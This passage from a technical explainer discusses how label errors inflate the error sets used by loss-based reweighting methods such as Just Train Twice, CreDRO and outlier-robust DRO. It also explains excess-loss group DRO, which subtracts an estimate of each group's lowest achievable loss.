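*Reward Bias Substitution* cites a method that corrects for several known shortcuts at once and brings the correlations with them close to zero, but this doesn't address unknown shortcuts. Methods that use only errors or losses don't require naming a shortcut in advance, which might make them less likely to replace one shortcut with another. However, the errors or losses they use still depend on which shortcuts the first model or the learner picked up.

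### Label errors among the hard examples

Suppose that 2% of 10,000 training examples are minority examples, which break the shortcut, another 3% have wrong labels, and the first model misclassifies 90% of each group. Ignoring ordinary mistakes, its error set contains 180 minority examples and 270 label errors, so 60% of it is label errors. The model misclassifies both groups at the same rate, so label errors outnumber minority examples in the error set only because they are more common in the training data.

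Upweighting the error set by a factor of 6 raises the minority examples' share of the total weight from 2% to 9%, but it also raises the wrong labels' share from 3% to 13%. Larger factors can do more damage. If 97% of the labels for a common kind of example are right, and the first model again misclassifies nine tenths of the wrongly labelled ones, a factor of 50 gives the wrong labels 58% of the weight. A second model that can't tell the mislabelled examples from the others should then give the wrong answer for every example of this kind. A network could avoid this by memorising the bad labels, but the strong penalties and early stopping that make upweighting work also make memorising harder.

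Korakakis and Vlachos acknowledge that minimax training has the same weakness, because noisy examples with high losses may lead the auxiliary to produce bad weights, and a more capable auxiliary may overfit to particular high-loss examples. They also point out that self-paced learning, another way of weighting examples, does the opposite and emphasises easy examples first. Whether it is better to emphasise hard or easy examples depends on why the hard ones are hard.

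Real error sets can be as badly mislabeled as the invented one. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues disputed more than half of the labels among GPT-4o-mini's errors on SNLI, compared with 4% for ordinary SNLI pairs. SNLI-hard has a milder form of this problem, because it consists of the pairs that a classifier got wrong, about a third of the test set. If 4% of the test labels are wrong and the classifier misses 80% of those pairs, about 10% of SNLI-hard is mislabeled, and a better model may lose points there for correct answers.

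### Does noise look different from a minority group?

Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that label errors are less of a threat than this suggests. In their view, the loss on a mislabeled example fluctuates erratically during training, while the loss on a minority example stays high because similar examples are rare. A method that selects examples by loss should therefore choose minority examples consistently and mislabeled ones only occasionally.

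Wang, Faza and colleagues' method, CreDRO, trains several networks with CVaR at different levels. One network trains on the hardest half of each batch, another on the whole batch, and the rest on fractions in between. The method uses disagreement between the networks to measure uncertainty. To test the effect of label noise, the researchers randomly changed 10% or 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-10. They measured how often the ensemble was more uncertain about an image from another dataset than about a CIFAR-10 test image. The table gives the scores for images from CIFAR-100, where 50% would be chance.

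| Ensemble of five networks | 10% wrong labels | 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| CreDRO | 87.1% | 83.6% |
| Ordinary training (credal wrapper) | 86.2% | 81.7% |
| Random examples upweighted | 84.9% | 78.9% |

CreDRO scored 91.4% without wrong labels, so they hurt it. But even with them, choosing examples by loss worked better than choosing them at random, and CreDRO did slightly better than ordinary training. This is evidence that mild upweighting of high-loss examples can still help when there is a good deal of random label noise.

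The experiment doesn't establish the explanation, because it has no minority groups and doesn't measure worst-group accuracy, and the researchers don't report how often the mislabelled images were among the selected ones. The explanation is also doubtful. A wrong label stays wrong in every epoch, so a network that has learned the right rule should keep giving a mislabelled example a high loss until the network memorises that example. Counting how often each mislabelled image is in the hardest half would settle the question with fairly little work.

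CreDRO also selects the hardest half of the images, so if 20% of all labels are wrong, they make up at most 40% of the selection. CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ selects only the hardest 5%, which could all be mislabeled. Random label changes are an easier test than human errors because they have no pattern. Human annotators tend to make the same mistakes on similar examples, and a minimax auxiliary could learn to upweight those examples as a group.

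### Discarding the highest losses

Outlier-robust DRO takes the threat more seriously. It assumes that some fraction $\epsilon$ of the data is bad and leaves it out of the worst case. With the losses sorted from highest to lowest as $\ell_{(1)},\ell_{(2)},\dots$, a simple version of CVaR with this change is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{k=\epsilon N+1}^{(\epsilon+\alpha)N}\ell_{(k)}$$

It drops the $\epsilon N$ highest losses and averages the next $\alpha N$.

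In the set with 180 minority examples and 270 label errors, the natural choice is to drop the 270 examples with the highest losses. If every label error has a higher loss than every minority example, this removes all the errors and keeps all the minority examples. If the two kinds are evenly mixed, it removes 162 label errors and 108 of the minority examples, and 60% of the remaining 180 examples are still label errors. A model that relies on a shortcut is unlikely to separate the two kinds by loss, since it is confidently wrong about both.

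Checking the labels by hand avoids this uncertainty when the list is short. Someone who reads 450 examples out of 10,000 could correct nearly all the label errors and keep the 180 minority examples. On MultiNLI, the first model of Just Train Twice misclassifies about 30% of the 206,175 training pairs, so a person would have to read about 60,000 pairs.

### Subtracting the loss that can't be avoided

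Label noise concentrated in one group causes the problem that Słowik and Bottou described for data from bad cameras. Suppose group A has clean labels that a good model could predict perfectly, and group B has binary labels, a random 20% of which are wrong. The best a model can do on B is to give the correct label a probability of 80%, which yields a cross-entropy of 0.50. If the current losses are 0.40 on A and 0.55 on B, group DRO puts more weight on B, although only 0.05 of B's loss can be removed, compared with all 0.40 of A's.

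Their correction leads to what is called an excess-loss objective. If $L_g^*$ is the lowest loss that the allowed models can reach on group $g$ alone, it is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\big(L_g(\theta)-L_g^*\big)$$

The excess is now 0.40 for A and 0.05 for B, so training concentrates on A. The difficulty is that nobody knows $L_g^*$.

Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, estimate it for hospital patients, whom they group by which medical tests they have had. They prove that if two groups come from the same population and one has had extra tests, its lowest achievable loss is no higher, provided that the model can ignore the extra results. A high loss may just mean that a group's tests reveal little. For each group, they estimate the lowest loss as follows:

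1. Split the group's training patients into several parts and hold one out.
2. Use cross-validation within the other parts to choose among simple models and small networks.
3. Train the chosen model on those parts and measure its loss on the held-out one.
4. Repeat this for every part and average the losses.
5. Subtract a margin for uncertainty, but don't let the estimate fall below zero.

Choosing a model and scoring it on the same patients would make the estimate too low, so the two steps use different patients. The margin guards against estimates that are too high, which would hide some of a group's excess loss and reduce that group's weight. It is larger for small groups because their estimates are noisier, so those groups tend to get some extra weight. An error that is the same for every group does no harm, because shifting every group's excess loss by the same amount doesn't change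 which is largest.

Konti and colleagues report reductions of up to 79% in worst-group loss and up to 95% in excess loss compared with other methods. Their system also includes a separate encoder for each group and a way of sharing information between groups, so the reductions can't be attributed to the objective alone.

When groups are defined by label and shortcut, as the four Waterbirds groups are, the excess-loss objective is the same as ordinary group DRO, because the lowest achievable loss is zero for every group. For example, every image in the group "waterbirds on land" has the label "waterbird", so a model that always answers "waterbird" has zero loss on this group, whatever the photographs show and however many of the labels are wrong. The objective can help only when a group contains more than one label, as it does when groups are hospitals, cameras or demographic categories. It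 also requires group labels, so it does not help Just Train Twice or minimax training.
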